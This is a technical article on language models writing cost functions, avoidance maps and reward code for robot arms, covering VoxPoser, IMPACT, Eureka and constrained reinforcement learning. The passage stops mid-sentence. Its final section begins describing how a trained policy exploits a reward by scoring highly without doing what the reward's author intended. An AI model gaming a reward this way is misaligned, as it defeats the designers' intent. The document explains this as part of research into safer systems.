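# Language-model-written cost functions and avoidance maps for robot manipulation

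## What a robot cost function is and where a language model can write one

In robotics, a cost function is code that takes a state of the robot, or an action it might take, and returns a number. A higher number means a worse or less safe state or action. A reward function instead returns higher numbers for better progress on the task. Planning and learning algorithms generate many candidate motions and use these numbers to decide which to keep. For decades engineers wrote the scoring code by hand for each task. Since 2023 several research groups have had large language models write it from a sentence in ordinary language. Most of the robots in this research are manipulators, which are arms with a gripper, and they work close to objects they could break.

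*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the instruction "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase". The drawer part is easy to score. A reward function can increase as the gripper nears the handle, then increase further with each centimetre the drawer slides out. The vase part gives no position, distance or speed. A programmer might score it with a cost of 1 for every moment the gripper is within 5 cm of the vase and 0 otherwise, but the 5 cm is the programmer's choice.

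### Soft costs and hard constraints

Suppose the direct route to the handle is 40 cm long and five of its steps lie within the margin around the vase, while a detour of 55 cm avoids the margin (the numbers are invented). A planner scores each route as its length plus a weight of 2 for each step inside the margin. The direct route totals 50 and the detour 55, so the arm goes past the vase. With a weight of 4, the direct route totals 60 and the arm takes the detour. But if a chair blocks the detour and the next way round is 70 cm long, the arm goes past the vase again. The vase penalty is a soft cost, meaning a penalty added to the objective that enough task progress can outweigh.

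A hard constraint is a condition that a plan or action must satisfy, no matter how much breaking it would help the task. In the drawer scene, it bars the planner from every position inside the margin, which rules out the direct route. Sometimes no route remains. *Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues, 2025) deliberately includes two such cases for a simulated wheeled robot: a passage covered by a security camera and a kitchen with an animal in it. In both, the correct output is a report that no path exists, and the robot stays where it is.

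So the builder of a system has to decide whether "watch out for" means a soft cost or a hard constraint. The speaker would probably accept 4 cm of clearance instead of 5 but not a broken vase, which argues for a soft cost farther from the vase and a hard constraint close to it. A hard constraint keeps the robot out of only the region that the code describes. If the code places the vase 20 cm too far to the left, the planner will strictly avoid an empty patch of table.

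### From words to coordinates

Code of this kind needs the positions of the objects it refers to. A depth camera records a colour and a distance for each pixel, and the software uses these to build a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the visible surfaces of the scene. An open-vocabulary detector, a vision model that locates objects named in free text, finds the part of the image that shows the vase. The 3D points from that part are the robot's measurement of the vase. This step, which roboticists call grounding, links a word in the instruction to a measured object or region in the scene.

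A voxel grid divides the workspace into small cubes, or voxels, and stores a number for each. Huang and colleagues use 100 voxels along each side, a million in all. An avoidance map is a grid whose high values mark places to stay away from, and an affordance map is one whose high values mark places to move towards. The drawer instruction requires both, with high avoidance values around the vase and high affordance values at the handle.

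A motion planner searches for a low-cost path that satisfies the given constraints. A\* searches a grid cell by cell, while RRT\* grows a tree of random branches through free space. Planners for robot arms often sample many short motions, score each one, carry out the beginning of the best one, and repeat from the new position.

### The planner's sum and the trainer's budget

Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, write planning as the minimisation of a sum over time steps. For the drawer their formula becomes

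$$\min_{\text{motion}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big[\, C_{\text{task}}(s_t) + C_{\text{base}}(s_t) + C_{\text{vase}}(s_t) \,\big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the arm at step $t$, meaning the positions and velocities of its joints. $C_{\text{task}}$ falls as the gripper nears the handle. $C_{\text{base}}$ holds the permanent terms for collisions and joint limits. The warning about the vase is simply one more term. In the training data of Sharma and colleagues, the cost for an instruction to avoid an object was the negative of the distance to the object's centre, rescaled to a range from 0 to 255, so it fell steadily as the arm moved away. Every term in this sum is soft, the collision term included. Seffo and colleagues give the hard version: they take the free space $X$, subtract the forbidden region $C$, and let the planner minimise the summed cost over what is left, $X \setminus C$.

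Reinforcement learning needs a different formula. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action, and reinforcement learning improves it by trial and error. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward and the cost apart:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

$J_R(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in a run, $J_C(\pi)$ is its average total cost, and $d$ is a budget that the designer sets. Both totals usually discount each later step by a fixed factor. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the general form, with several cost functions and a separate limit for each. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the formula to vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions.

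A common way to solve the problem is to subtract $\lambda\,(J_C - d)$ from the reward total and adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ during training, raising it whenever the measured cost exceeds the budget. The designer still has to choose a budget, but no longer has to guess the weight on the vase as in the 40 cm example.

That budget limits the average cost over runs. Suppose a run has a cost of 1 if the arm knocks the vase and 0 if it does not, and $d$ is 0.1. A policy that knocks the vase in one run out of ten is then within budget. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, a budget on expected cost does not guarantee safety on individual trajectories. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes the enforcement as soft for this reason, and adds that the multiplier tends to oscillate and that results depend heavily on the training settings. In theory, a budget of zero prevents this, because costs that are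 never negative can average zero only if practically every run has zero cost. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines its problem with a zero budget, though a training algorithm may still fail to meet it.

### Why a language model comes in at all

A language model is needed because somebody has to write $C_{\text{vase}}$, or the cost that $J_C$ adds up, from only a sentence. Researchers have formally defined this task in two closely related ways. Seffo and colleagues define it as a function from an instruction to a forbidden region of space. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) defines it as a function from a sentence to a cost function, which returns 0 or 1 for each state and action.

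Huang and colleagues consider it impractical for a language model to steer the arm by writing out control signals as text, since an arm needs many numbers many times a second. The model can instead write scoring code once, and an ordinary computer can then run it as often as the controller needs. A person can also read the code before the robot moves.

A robot system can use such code as a map for its planner, as a reward or cost in training, or as a limit on the robot's commands during operation. These uses differ in when the language model is called and what information it has about the scene.

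### A map that a planner reads

Here the generated code runs at planning time and marks the space that the planner searches. Huang and colleagues call GPT-4 for each sub-task, such as grasping the handle or pulling the drawer open. They keep the code for the whole sub-task and rerun it on new camera data, so they don't need to call the model again if the vase moves. The model receives the instruction and a set of worked examples as text, but not the camera image. Its code calls the detector, so anything the detector misses is absent from the map.

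Seffo and colleagues call the model before planning starts and give it a written description of the surroundings and the constraint, including coordinates and any other numbers it needs. For a fireplace, for example, the user supplies the position, the heat intensity and the threshold that counts as safe. The model writes a short Python function that returns true if a given point is forbidden. The robot in these tests had no sensor that could help with the constraint, so the text was the only source of information about it.

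*CoRAL* (2026) has a language model write a planner's whole initial cost function for arms that push, flip or press on things, using a task description and the parameters of the scene. The prompt asks for a weighted sum of terms for distance to the goal, control effort and time, plus contact, alignment and force where relevant. The language model therefore sets the starting weights as well as the terms, and the worked example with the two routes shows how much a weight can matter.

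### A reward or cost for training

When the code is used for training, the language model writes it before the robot has learned the task, and the finished robot no longer runs it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls the model before training and again between training runs. The model receives the source code of the simulated environment, a text description of the task and, after each round, training statistics. There is demand for such help. In a survey the paper cites, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the rewards they arrive at are sub-optimal.

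Xue and colleagues ask the language model for a cost function instead. In the prompt, they explain what the numbers in the robot's state mean, state the safety constraint in words, and tell the model to be stricter than the constraint requires. The system then tests the function on recorded data and sends the results back to the model if the function marks too much or too little of the data as unsafe.

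In both systems, the language model works from a description of the training environment, without observations of the room where the robot will later operate. Any caution the drawer policy has learned about vases is stored in its network weights. If the owner later replaces the vase with a laptop and says "watch out for the laptop", the old cost function doesn't help, and the warning affects the robot's behavior only if the policy takes instructions as input and was trained on something similar.

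### A limit on commands while the robot runs

A safety filter changes a commanded action as little as possible to keep the robot in the safe set. It sits between the motors and whatever issues the commands, which may be a planner, a trained policy or a person with a joystick. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) queries a language model about each object in the scene, using a short description of the scene and the labels of that object and the one in the gripper. For a held cup of water and a laptop, the answer is that the cup must not tilt or pass above the laptop, and that the arm should approach the laptop with caution. Hand-written geometry turns each forbidden position into a barrier function, which is non-negative in safe states and limits how fast the robot may approach an unsafe one. The filter then checks the command at every time step without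 calling the model again.

In this system, the language model chooses from a fixed menu of twelve spatial relations, caution or no caution, and free or constrained rotation. It does not write a program. *From Words to Safety* (2025) does something similar for mobile robots: the model parses an instruction, which the user can give while the robot is running, into predefined constraint templates. Templates prevent most coding mistakes, but they cannot express conditions that their designers did not foresee. For example, a template that handles "keep away from the vase" may not handle "keep away from the vase unless the drawer is stuck".

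### From hand-written costs to generated ones

Hand-written obstacle costs are about forty years old. Khatib (1986) steered arms in real time with an artificial potential field, in which the target attracts the robot and obstacles repel it, and *CHOMP* (2013) optimised whole trajectories for both smoothness and obstacle avoidance. Costs like these depend on geometry, so a vase and a brick of the same size score the same. In 2022, Sharma and colleagues trained a network to produce a 2D cost map from an image and a sentence. In simulation, the robot followed instructions to stay away from an object in 95% of trials. However, the training scenes contained only four household products, and when the real robot was given instructions naming ten other objects, it succeeded with four. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that OpenAI's Codex, a language model for code, could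 without additional training write robot programs that call detectors and movement functions. Those programs mostly set the motion directly and didn't define a cost for a planner to minimise. In 2023, Huang and colleagues combined cost maps with model-written programs by having GPT-4 write code that builds avoidance and affordance maps, and Ma and colleagues used the same model to write rewards.

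Since then, researchers have focused mostly on rewards. In 2026, Xue and colleagues still described using language models to write costs for safe reinforcement learning as largely underexplored. Coding agents, which are language models that write robot controllers as programs, descend directly from Code as Policies. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) found that such an agent performs poorly under a safety constraint. Earlier evaluations did not reveal this because they measured whether the robot finished the task but not what it touched on the way.

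## Writing an avoidance map for a motion planner

VoxPoser uses two stages to turn the sentence about the drawer and the vase into a motion. GPT-4 first writes a program that fills voxel grids with numbers. Fixed software then smooths the grids, adds them together and searches the result for a path. Huang and colleagues wrote this second stage by hand, and it determines how much the warning about the vase affects the path.

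### From the sentence to a filled grid

GPT-4 first splits the instruction into sub-tasks. The system then prompts it separately for each smaller job, such as deciding which maps a sub-task needs, filling the affordance map, or filling the avoidance map. Each prompt includes 5 to 20 worked examples.

The later prompts contain only text passed on from the earlier ones. If GPT-4 includes the warning about the vase in the first sub-task but not in the second, the map includes the vase while the arm grasps the handle but not while it pulls the drawer open. Anyone debugging such a system should read the list of sub-tasks before the map code.

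To fill a map, GPT-4 writes Python that calls a short list of functions. For the vase, the program could look like this (simplified, with invented numbers):

```python
avoidance_map = get_empty_avoidance_map()   # 100 x 100 x 100 zeros
for vase in detect("vase"):
    set_voxel_by_radius(avoidance_map, vase["center"], radius_cm=10, value=1)
```

The call to `detect` runs three vision models in a row. OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, draws a box around the vase. Segment Anything traces the outline inside the box, and XMem tracks that outline across video frames. The software combines the outline with depth images from two cameras and returns the centre of the vase, the voxels it fills and the average direction its surface faces.

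The program passes the centre of the vase to `set_voxel_by_radius`, which sets every voxel within 10 cm of that point to 1. If the vase is 12 cm wide, its surface is 6 cm from the centre, so the margin is only 4 cm. To leave 10 cm of clearance, the program would have to add the vase's radius to the 10 cm radius or measure outward from the voxels the vase fills.

GPT-4 fills the affordance map in the same way, with high values at the handle. It can also fill maps for the gripper's orientation, opening and speed. The speed map holds a scale factor that starts at 1 everywhere, so a value of 0.5 around the vase halves the arm's speed there. "Watch out for the vase" could mean a detour, a slower pass or both, and the maps GPT-4 fills determine which the robot does.

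### From the grid to a motion

At this point the avoidance map is a ball of ones in a grid of zeros, and the affordance map is little more than a spot at the handle. A planner in the empty space between them has no slope to follow. The software therefore applies a Euclidean distance transform to the affordance map, replacing the number in each voxel with the distance to the target. It applies a Gaussian filter to the avoidance map, which blurs the ball into a smooth hill. It also rescales the maps to a common range and combines them with a weight of 2 for affordance and 1 for avoidance.

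The paper's account of the signs is inconsistent. In the introduction, Huang and colleagues give the area around the vase low values. In their list of functions, high avoidance values repel the robot. They then define the planner's cost as the negative of the weighted sum of both maps, which would make the area around the vase cheap if high values repel. The distance transform adds another reversal, because it produces larger numbers farther from the handle. A version that behaves as they intend is

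$$C(p) = 2\,D(p) + A(p)$$

where $D(p)$ is the normalised distance from position $p$ to the target and $A(p)$ is the smoothed, normalised avoidance value. A builder who reuses the released code can test the signs by placing one target and one obstacle in an empty grid and printing the combined cost at each. The cost should be low at the target and high at the obstacle.

Huang and colleagues' planner runs a greedy search on this cost, repeatedly stepping to the lowest-cost neighbouring position. It then looks up the orientation, speed and gripper opening for each position on the path. The planner computes a new path five times a second, and the arm carries out only the first waypoint of each. It can replan this often because each new path needs only fresh camera data, not a new call to GPT-4.

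The planner searches only for a path for the gripper, so the elbow and forearm can pass through the high-cost region around the vase without adding to the cost. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation and think planning for the whole arm would probably be better.

### Why the vase can drop out of the plan

The avoidance map is a soft cost, which the planner weighs against progress towards the handle. Suppose, for illustration, that the normalised distance to the handle, $D$, falls from 1 to 0 over 100 voxels. Each one-voxel step towards the handle then reduces $D$ by 0.01, which lowers the total cost by 0.02 because $D$ has a weight of 2. If the vase lies ahead, the same step also raises the avoidance cost $A$, and the gripper turns aside only where $A$ rises by more than 0.02 per voxel.

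Let the hill around the vase be a Gaussian with a height of 1 and a width (standard deviation) of 10 voxels. Its steepest slope is

$$\frac{e^{-1/2}}{10} \approx 0.061$$

which is three times the threshold, so the gripper goes round. On a head-on approach the slope reaches 0.02 about 22 voxels from the centre of the vase, and from there a step forward costs more than it saves. If each voxel is 1 cm wide, the gripper starts to turn 22 cm away. GPT-4 never wrote that distance. It follows from the filter width and the two weights.

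Now the user adds, "and whatever you do, don't touch the laptop." GPT-4 gives the laptop a value of 10 and leaves the vase at 1, which seems a sensible reading. The software then divides the map by its largest value, so the hill around the laptop is 1 high and the hill around the vase is 0.1 high, with a steepest slope of 0.006. Because that slope is below 0.02, the planner ignores the warning about the vase. Huang and colleagues describe the positions their search returns as collision-free, so an ordinary collision check may still stop the gripper from hitting the vase, but the extra margin the user asked for is gone.

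Any second object has the same effect even if its value is only just over three times that of the vase, rather than ten times. The error is hard to find by reading the program because the line about the vase has not changed and the line about the laptop is reasonable.

If there is only one hazard, though, its value hardly matters. GPT-4 could write 1 or 1,000 for the vase, and normalisation would turn both into 1. The target's position does matter, because it sets the slope of $D$. If the handle is in a corner of the cube, the farthest voxel is about 173 voxels away and each step towards the handle lowers the cost by only 0.012, so the planner keeps farther from the same vase.

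All this assumes that the software smooths first and normalises second, but Huang and colleagues don't state the order. In the reverse order, the map can fail to steer the gripper around even a single vase. A ball of ones with a radius of 5 voxels contains about 520 of them, and a Gaussian filter with a width of 10 voxels spreads them so thinly that the peak falls to about 0.03. The steepest slope is then about 0.002, a tenth of what it takes to turn the gripper. A builder should check this order in the code along with the signs.

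Dividing the map by a fixed constant instead of its largest value would stop one object from weakening the protection of another. The absolute numbers that the language model writes would then matter, so the prompt would have to define a scale for them. With either method, avoiding the vase is still not a hard constraint.

### What the VoxPoser tests measured

Huang and colleagues tested VoxPoser on a real Franka Emika Panda arm with five tabletop tasks, running each task ten times under normal conditions and ten times with disturbances. In the disturbed trials, they applied random forces to the arm, moved objects, or undid the robot's progress, for example by pulling a drawer open while the arm was closing it. VoxPoser succeeded in 88% of the undisturbed trials and 70% of the disturbed ones. For comparison, they had a language model choose the settings for ready-made movements such as "move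 to position" and "open gripper", following the approach of Code as Policies. This method succeeded in 24% of the undisturbed trials and none of the disturbed ones.

Only one of the five tasks included something to avoid. The robot had to move to the top of one object while staying away from another, both chosen from six: an apple, a banana, a bowl, headphones, a mug and a wooden block. VoxPoser succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, nine undisturbed and eight disturbed, while the comparison system failed in all 20 of its trials. VoxPoser's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%. Most of the errors on the real robot came from perception.

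The simulated tests were larger, with 13 tasks, 2,766 different instructions and 20 runs per task and condition. When neither the type of instruction nor its details (such as the colour of a block) had appeared in the prompt, VoxPoser succeeded in 65.0% of the runs that involved handling objects and 76.7% of those with a spatial condition. The ready-made movements succeeded in 17.5% and 25.0%. A learned cost map modelled on Sharma and colleagues' version failed every time.

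Four of the simulated tasks are most relevant to avoidance. The first number in each cell is for details that could appear in the prompt or training data, and the second is for new ones.

| Simulated task | VoxPoser | Ready-made movements | Learned cost map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a place, staying a stated distance from an object | 85% / 90% | 15% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
| Move to a place, at a stated speed when near an object | 100% / 95% | 10% / 0% | 80% / 0% |
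| Push an object to a place | 80% / 75% | 20% / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| Push an object to a place, staying away from an obstacle | 45% / 55% | 0% / 10% | 0% / 0% |

The last two rows show that, when the robot is pushing something, adding a warning about an obstacle to the instruction lowered success by 35 points for familiar details and 20 points for new ones. In these tasks the map has to steer the pushed object, and the planner predicts that object's path with a very simple model, in which the object slides the same distance and direction as the push.

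The first row is the strongest evidence that a language model can write a usable avoidance map. But those instructions gave the distance, which ranged from 3 to 11 centimetres, so GPT-4 only had to copy it into the code. These runs don't show whether the model chooses a good distance when the instruction doesn't give one, as in "Watch out for the vase."

The results also date from 2023, so GPT-4 and the detector are both old by now. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes in the code, but it wouldn't change the weights, the normalisation or the restriction to the gripper, which are part of the fixed software.

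### Grading every object for contact

In VoxPoser, the avoidance map starts at zero and stays there around any object that nobody has asked the robot to avoid. *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to ask by having GPT-4o, a vision-language model, grade every object in the scene for how poorly it tolerates contact.

The robot has to reach a target in clutter. In one scene, a toy bear and a wine glass stand between the gripper and a spice jar. A planner that forbids all contact either finds no path or has to lift the arm over everything, which may be impossible inside a cupboard. A person would push the bear aside without touching the glass.

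A segmentation model first outlines and numbers the objects in a camera image. GPT-4o receives this image, a list of the objects and some general principles about contact, and grades each object with a whole number from 0 to 10. The toy bear got a 3 and the wine glass an 8. The target gets −1 instead, which draws the planner towards it. GPT-4o writes no code in this system. Fixed software copies the grades into a voxel grid and flattens the grid into a map seen from above, keeping the highest grade in each vertical column.

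The planner may push objects with a grade of 5 or lower, but it rejects any gripper position that overlaps an object with a grade of 6 or higher. A one-point difference in grade can therefore turn a soft cost into a hard limit, and GPT-4o assigns the grades using only a picture and a few sentences of guidance.

A grade alone is not enough to plan a push. The bear is harmless to touch, but not if it slides into the wine glass. So for each point on the edge of a pushable object, the software samples several pushes that run roughly straight into the surface there, with small variations in distance and angle. It works out where the object would end up and scores the result. A push that hits nothing scores 1, one that drives the object into another low-cost object scores 0.6, one into a high-cost object scores 0.1, and one into the target scores 0.025. The average of these scores, with straighter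 pushes counting for more, is the safety score $f_s$ of that point. The final map value is

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)\,(10 - 10 f_s)$$

where $M$ is GPT-4o's grade and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Ling and colleagues call the map anisotropic, meaning that the cost of touching an object depends on the side from which the robot touches it.

The bear's grade is 3, and this example uses $\alpha = 0.5$. Every sampled push from the left is safe, so $f_s = 1$ and $M' = 1.5$. Three of four equally likely pushes from the right drive the bear into the wine glass and one is safe, so $f_s = (3 \times 0.1 + 1)/4 = 0.325$ and $M' = 1.5 + 0.5 \times 6.75 \approx 4.9$.

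The planner is a version of A\* with three kinds of action. In the experiments, moving cost 1 per unit of distance, rotating the gripper cost 1.8, and pushing cost $8 + 10M'$. The push from the left therefore costs 23 and the push from the right about 57, before a further penalty for gripper positions close to fragile objects. Because of this difference, the planner will travel up to about 34 units farther to push the bear from the safe side. Changing the grade has a smaller effect here, since each extra point adds only 5 to the cost of the push.

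The planner also tracks where each push leaves an object, so it can plan several pushes ahead. In one of the paper's examples, it turns the gripper and pushes a stack of books aside at a total cost of 23.5, compared with 50 for a detour without any contact.

### How well the graded map worked

Ling and colleagues compared several planners in 20 simulated scenes:

| Planner | Reached the target | Success | Average displacement of unsafe objects |
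|---|---|---|---|
| Grades and push direction (the full system) | 78.00% | 73.75% | 2.51 cm |
| Grades with A\*, no push direction | 58.25% | 57.50% | 3.82 cm |
| Grades with RRT | 62.91% | 57.25% | 7.84 cm |
| Collision-free RRT | 66.75% | 28.75% | 6.47 cm |
| Collision-free A\* with push direction | 23.33% | 15.75% | 1.93 cm |

The best of the planners that tried to avoid all contact reached the target in two thirds of trials but succeeded in 28.75%. Its paths were free of collisions when planned but not when executed, because the arm sometimes had no smooth sequence of joint positions that followed the path, and it came too close to the obstacles.

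A trial succeeded if the arm reached the target with less than 100 seconds of contact, moved every unsafe object by less than 10 cm, and hit objects whose grades added up to less than 10. These limits are generous, since the arm could hit a wine glass with a grade of 8, push it 9 cm and still succeed. The limit on grades also favours planners that minimise GPT-4o's grades, because it uses those same grades. A human annotator chose the unsafe objects, so the displacement figures depend less on GPT-4o's grades. The collision-free A\* planner moved fragile objects slightly less than the full system did, though it seldom reached the target.

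Ling and colleagues also tested how much GPT-4o's grades and the fixed code's push direction each contributed. Setting every grade to 0, which let the planner push anything, lowered success from 73.75% to 65.00%. Keeping the grades but removing the push direction lowered it to 57.50%. The grades therefore added about 9 points, and the push direction added about 16. With RRT, which doesn't use push direction, the grades added about 13 points. The grades helped in both cases, but in these scenes a builder with limited time would gain more from better predicting where pushed objects end up.

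The full system succeeded in 61% of trials across ten scenes on a real arm, where it also had to find and outline the objects in camera images before placing the grades in the grid. Sometimes part of the robot caught on an obstacle, such as a toy bear on the way to a bottle of glue. In other runs the gripper hit something before or while it rotated, or GPT-4o's grades did not match what people would want. The robot follows its plan without looking again, so it cannot correct for an object that moves unexpectedly. Replanning five times a second, as VoxPoser does, would help, but IMPACT's planner has to search over sequences of pushes, which takes far more computation than a greedy descent.

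Ling and colleagues also asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos without knowing which method had produced each video. Each person judged 20 pairs from simulation and the same ten pairs from the real robot. In every comparison, people preferred the planner with GPT-4o's grades in more cases than the alternative, though not always by much. With RRT as the planner, they preferred the graded version in 11 of 20 cases and the collision-free version in six, with no preference in three. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

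### Hazards the user names and hazards the model grades

VoxPoser and IMPACT both give the planner a grid of costs, but VoxPoser protects objects the user mentions, while IMPACT protects objects that look fragile to GPT-4o. Only IMPACT therefore keeps away from a wine glass the user hasn't mentioned. If a vase looks sturdy but the user glued it together this morning, only a warning from the user helps, and IMPACT's prompt has no place for one. IMPACT's grades also cover only contact, so they can't represent the risk of carrying a cup of water above a laptop.

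IMPACT avoids the problem with the laptop and the vase. GPT-4o grades objects on a fixed scale from 0 to 10, and the software doesn't divide by the largest grade in the scene, so adding a laptop with a grade of 10 doesn't rescale the wine glass's grade of 8. GPT-4o may still grade the same glass differently when the objects around it change. The prompt encourages this because Ling and colleagues want the tolerance to depend on those objects.

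The user can also name the objects that the robot is allowed to hit. Ling and colleagues compared their system with LAPP, an earlier method that takes instructions such as "can collide with toys" and treats everything else as forbidden. LAPP succeeded in 25% of the simulated trials. On the real robot, it succeeded in 49% of trials with objects it had seen in training and 40% with new ones, although the new objects appeared in only two of the ten scenes. It often pushed the permitted object along its own path until the object blocked the way. This failure reflects poor prediction of pushes and is little evidence against the instruction format. Listing permitted objects has a safety advantage, because a forgotten object stays protected, whereas VoxPoser leaves it unprotected.

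The same map could use both sources. The model would first grade every object, and a warning from the user would then raise the grade of the object it names. The map should keep the fixed scale, because otherwise a strong warning about one object will again weaken the protection of the others.

### Successors from 2026

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models*, replace the scale with a yes-or-no judgment of whether the robot may touch an object. Their robot is a small car-like vehicle that has to pass curtains and empty boxes. An open-vocabulary detector proposes objects that might be movable, and a vision-language model confirms or rejects each one for the task. The system then divides the laser scanner's points into those the robot must keep a minimum distance from and those it may touch.

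Anything that the model has not confirmed as movable stays in the protected group. Li and colleagues thus reverse VoxPoser's default, so the robot detours around an object that the detector misses instead of hitting it. One of their clean-up steps weakens this protection, because it completes the outline of a movable object by adding all nearby points to it. If a vase stands close enough to a movable curtain, the software marks the near side of the vase as something the robot may touch.

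The vision-language model is too slow to examine every scan, so the system calls it only after the robot has travelled a certain distance or a certain time has passed. Between calls, the system shifts the old outlines to match the robot's new viewpoint. If a push fails, the software moves the points at the contact into the protected group, and the robot backs away and plans again. IMPACT has no such correction, so a wrong grade lasts for the whole run. Li and colleagues report that their planner outperformed the alternatives in simulation and on the real vehicle. An arm is a harder case because it has to track contact along its whole length and in three dimensions.

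*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) tests a version of VoxPoser adapted to a robot that drives around a home, with flat maps of the floor in place of the voxel grid. For each obstacle, the language model chooses which number goes into which map. It might set a clearance of 50 cm from a baby and a speed of 60% within 30 cm of the baby. With those numbers, the slow zone lies entirely inside the clearance, so it matters only when the robot has already come too close. The planner uses A\* instead of greedy search. A\* compares the total cost of whole routes, as in the example of the 40 cm and 55 cm routes, so the slope of 0.02 no longer decides whether the robot turns aside.

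A grid of positions is also a poor description of tasks that depend on force and contact. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, VoxPoser's first attempts opened a door in 6.7% of trials and a fridge in 18.3%. After less than three minutes of practice, in which the robot learned a model of how the door or fridge responds, the rates rose to 88.3% and 91.7%. Without the original paths as a starting point, learning had not finished after 12 hours.

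*Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the map with a program of costs for such tasks. A vision-language model divides the task into stages. For each stage, it selects costs from a library and writes the condition that ends the stage. Some costs apply throughout the stage and others only at its end. Before the real arm moves, the system builds a simulated copy of the scene, a planner tries the program there, and the model revises the program after seeing the resulting motions. Lu and colleagues report better results than strong baselines on four tabletop tasks. A simulated trial could reveal that the vase's penalty is too weak before anything breaks, if the simulation contains the vase and the model checks how close the arm came to it.

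## Writing reward and cost code for training a policy

Nobody can tell how good a reward function is until a policy has trained on it. Eureka, the system in which Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write rewards, therefore trains a policy on every candidate and keeps the code whose policy performs best. This search produces strong rewards for opening a drawer, but it can also remove the terms that protect a vase next to the drawer if the performance measure doesn't include the vase.

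### How Eureka searches for a reward

GPT-4 receives a short task description, such as "to open the cabinet door". A script extracts the lines of the simulator's source code that compute the robot's observations, and these show which variables GPT-4 can use. The prompt contains no template or example rewards. GPT-4 has to return a Python function that outputs the total reward and a list of its components.

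The system requests 16 such functions at a time, partly because some of them crash. If 70% of candidates fail to run and the failures are independent, all 16 fail with probability $0.7^{16} \approx 0.003$, or about once in 300 rounds. With a failure rate of 95%, this would happen in 44% of rounds. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 candidates ran.

Each working candidate then trains a policy, and a fitness function scores the result. A fitness function is a trusted measure of task success. For the cabinet, it returns 1 if the drawer is open by more than 39 cm and 0 otherwise. Training directly on this measure is hard, because an untrained arm hardly ever opens the drawer and so gets 0 whatever it does. The reward has to lead the policy to the open drawer, and the fitness function only checks whether it got there. The search looks for

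$$R^* = \arg\max_{R} \; F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that results from training with reward $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is the fitness function.

GPT-4 next receives the round's best code and a text summary of the values of each reward component and the fitness score at about ten points during training. Under the prompt's rules of thumb, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero and rescale any component that is much larger than the others. It may rescale, rewrite or discard a component that hardly changes. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions, and the cycle runs for five rounds.

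In one example, the task was to make a humanoid run as fast as possible. A component called `track_reward` had stayed at 0 throughout training, so GPT-4 discarded it and added a reward for upright posture. In the next round, the posture reward stayed at about 3.3 while the velocity reward climbed from 1 to over 200. GPT-4 rescaled both and added a penalty for energy use, and the fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

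Ma and colleagues generate 80 candidate rewards per search, in five rounds of 16, and run the search five times from scratch, for a total of 400 candidates per task. Each candidate whose code executes needs its own training run. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Hundreds of training runs are practical in simulation, but not on a physical arm near breakable objects.

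### Results on 29 simulated tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, including legged robots, a drone, an arm and pairs of humanlike hands. They compared its rewards with ones written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Their headline claim is that Eureka outperforms the human experts on 83% of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because 83% is 24 of the 29 tasks, and they describe Eureka as better than or on par with the experts on 24 tasks.

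Eureka's second headline result is a mean gain of 52% over human rewards. On the scale used, training directly on the fitness function scores 0, and a human reward that improves on that scores 1. Because a few results were extreme, Eureka limited every score to the range from 0 to 3 before averaging, so a task could count as a gain of up to 200% but a loss of at most 100%. On the other hand, all methods used training settings that suited the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

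Removing the text summaries, so that GPT-4 saw only the fitness score, lowered the average result on the nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator by 28.6%. Writing 16 candidates and then rewriting them in a second round of 16 worked better than writing 32 at once. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 but still matched or beat the human rewards on most of the Isaac Gym tasks.

Language to Rewards (Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the model much less freedom. The model first fills in a template that describes the motion, such as which objects should be close together. A second prompt then turns each line into a call to a reward function that a person wrote in advance. Ma and colleagues built similar templates for their own tasks, using pieces of the human rewards where they could. The templates performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on harder ones, even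 when compared with only Eureka's first round. However, Ma and colleagues designed the templates themselves, and they acknowledge that such design choices can change the results drastically.

A builder might still prefer templates for safety, because a person can test each function once and reuse it. The functions in this comparison would protect a vase poorly, though. All terms have equal weight, and the function for keeping two objects apart rewards every extra centimetre of distance without limit, so a hand two metres from the vase would still get more reward by moving away. In the prompt, Ma and colleagues also describe this function as making the objects "get closer to each other", evidently a line they copied from the opposite function.

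### A speed penalty that fades at high speed

A policy exploits a reward when it collects a high score without doing what the author of the reward wanted. Errors that don't crash the code make this possible, and Ma and colleagues print one in full, as an example of a successful edit. A simulated hand had to turn an object to one target orientation after another. GPT-4 proposed a penalty for large angular velocities, to keep the spinning stable, and wrote code that subtracts

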